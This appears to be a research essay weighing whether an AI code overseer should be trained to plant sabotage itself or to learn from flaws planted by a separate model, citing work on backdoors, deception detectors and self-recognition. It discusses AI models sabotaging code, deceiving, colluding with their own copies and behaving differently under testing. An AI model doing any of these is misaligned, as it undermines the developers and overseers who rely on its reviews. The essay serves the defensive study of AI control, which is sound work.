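If an overseer isn't good enough at finding sabotage, there is a reasonable case for training it to write some. Saboteurs change their methods, so any fixed set of examples goes out of date, but an overseer that can invent new sabotage can keep making its own examples to practise on. It could also find its blind spots by planting flaws and checking whether a fresh copy of itself detects them. The training might add little danger, because capable models can already write sabotage when asked. Engels and colleagues got working backdoors from ordinary models without special training.

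But most of these benefits come from having good fakes to study, which a separate model can supply. Choi and colleagues' bug fixer did almost as well when a separate model planted the bugs, and CriticGPT learned from bugs that people had planted. A separate model can also keep producing new flaws and testing them on copies of the overseer, so the overseer can keep practising without learning to deceive.

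Labelled fakes made elsewhere also have problems. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as strategic deception, which means deliberately trying to create a false belief for some purpose. A model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice may have learned only a reflex, like an opossum playing dead when threatened. A model told to act as a dishonest character may just be playing a part. A detector trained on these examples may not recognise a system that deceives people in pursuit of its own goals.

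This is less of a problem for sabotaged code. A missing permission check is dangerous whatever the motive, so a developer can label the flaw without knowing what the model intended. But the labelled flaws may still differ from those a real saboteur would plant. EleutherAI retested five probes trained on labelled lies and found that each tended to rate lies as *less* suspicious than honest statements on at least one unfamiliar dataset. Training the overseer to make its own fakes wouldn't solve this, because those fakes would also be artificial.

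An overseer may also learn more from another model's fakes if the two models make different mistakes. Goel and colleagues found that strong models trained on weaker models' labels improved more when the strong and weak models made different mistakes. The link was much weaker, but still present, after accounting for the difference in accuracy. They tested ordinary language tasks, so the result may not carry over to sabotage, but it gives some reason to prefer fakes from a model whose mistakes differ from the overseer's.

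The main argument against training the overseer itself to deceive is that it may end up with both the skill to sabotage work and the access to do it. An overseer may see an entire program, know what other reviewers tend to miss, and have permission to make changes. Deception training would reward it for exploiting this knowledge. It would not necessarily sabotage real work, since a model can learn to do something only in training exercises. But narrow training can have wider effects. St. Amand and colleagues found that when they trained models to recognise their own text, the models also began to favour it, and they warn that a model that recognises work by its copies might collude with those copies.

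How much risk is worth taking with deception training depends partly on how common sabotage is. Suppose one code change in a thousand contains sabotage, and an overseer catches 70 percent of these cases after studying labelled fakes, or 75 percent after deception training. In 100,000 changes, the overseer trained in deception would catch five more cases. If it can also edit code, and the training leads it to plant more than five equally harmful flaws that nobody catches, the training has done more harm than good.

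A developer would struggle to show that the overseer rarely plants flaws itself. To establish with 95 percent confidence that it plants fewer than five per 100,000 changes, the developer would have to inspect about 60,000 changes perfectly and find no planted flaws. The overseer might also behave differently during the test. However, if one change in ten contained sabotage, the same training would help the overseer catch 500 more cases, and the possible benefit would be much harder to dismiss.

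Using a separate model to plant the flaws avoids most of this trade-off. The developer can keep that model away from real code, train the overseer on its fakes, and delete it afterwards. The overseer is never rewarded for fooling anyone, but some danger remains because it still learns a good deal about sabotage from the fakes. On current evidence, a separate planter is the better choice, though that would be worth reconsidering if an experiment found that planting flaws gave an overseer a clearly higher d′ than studying the same flaws did.
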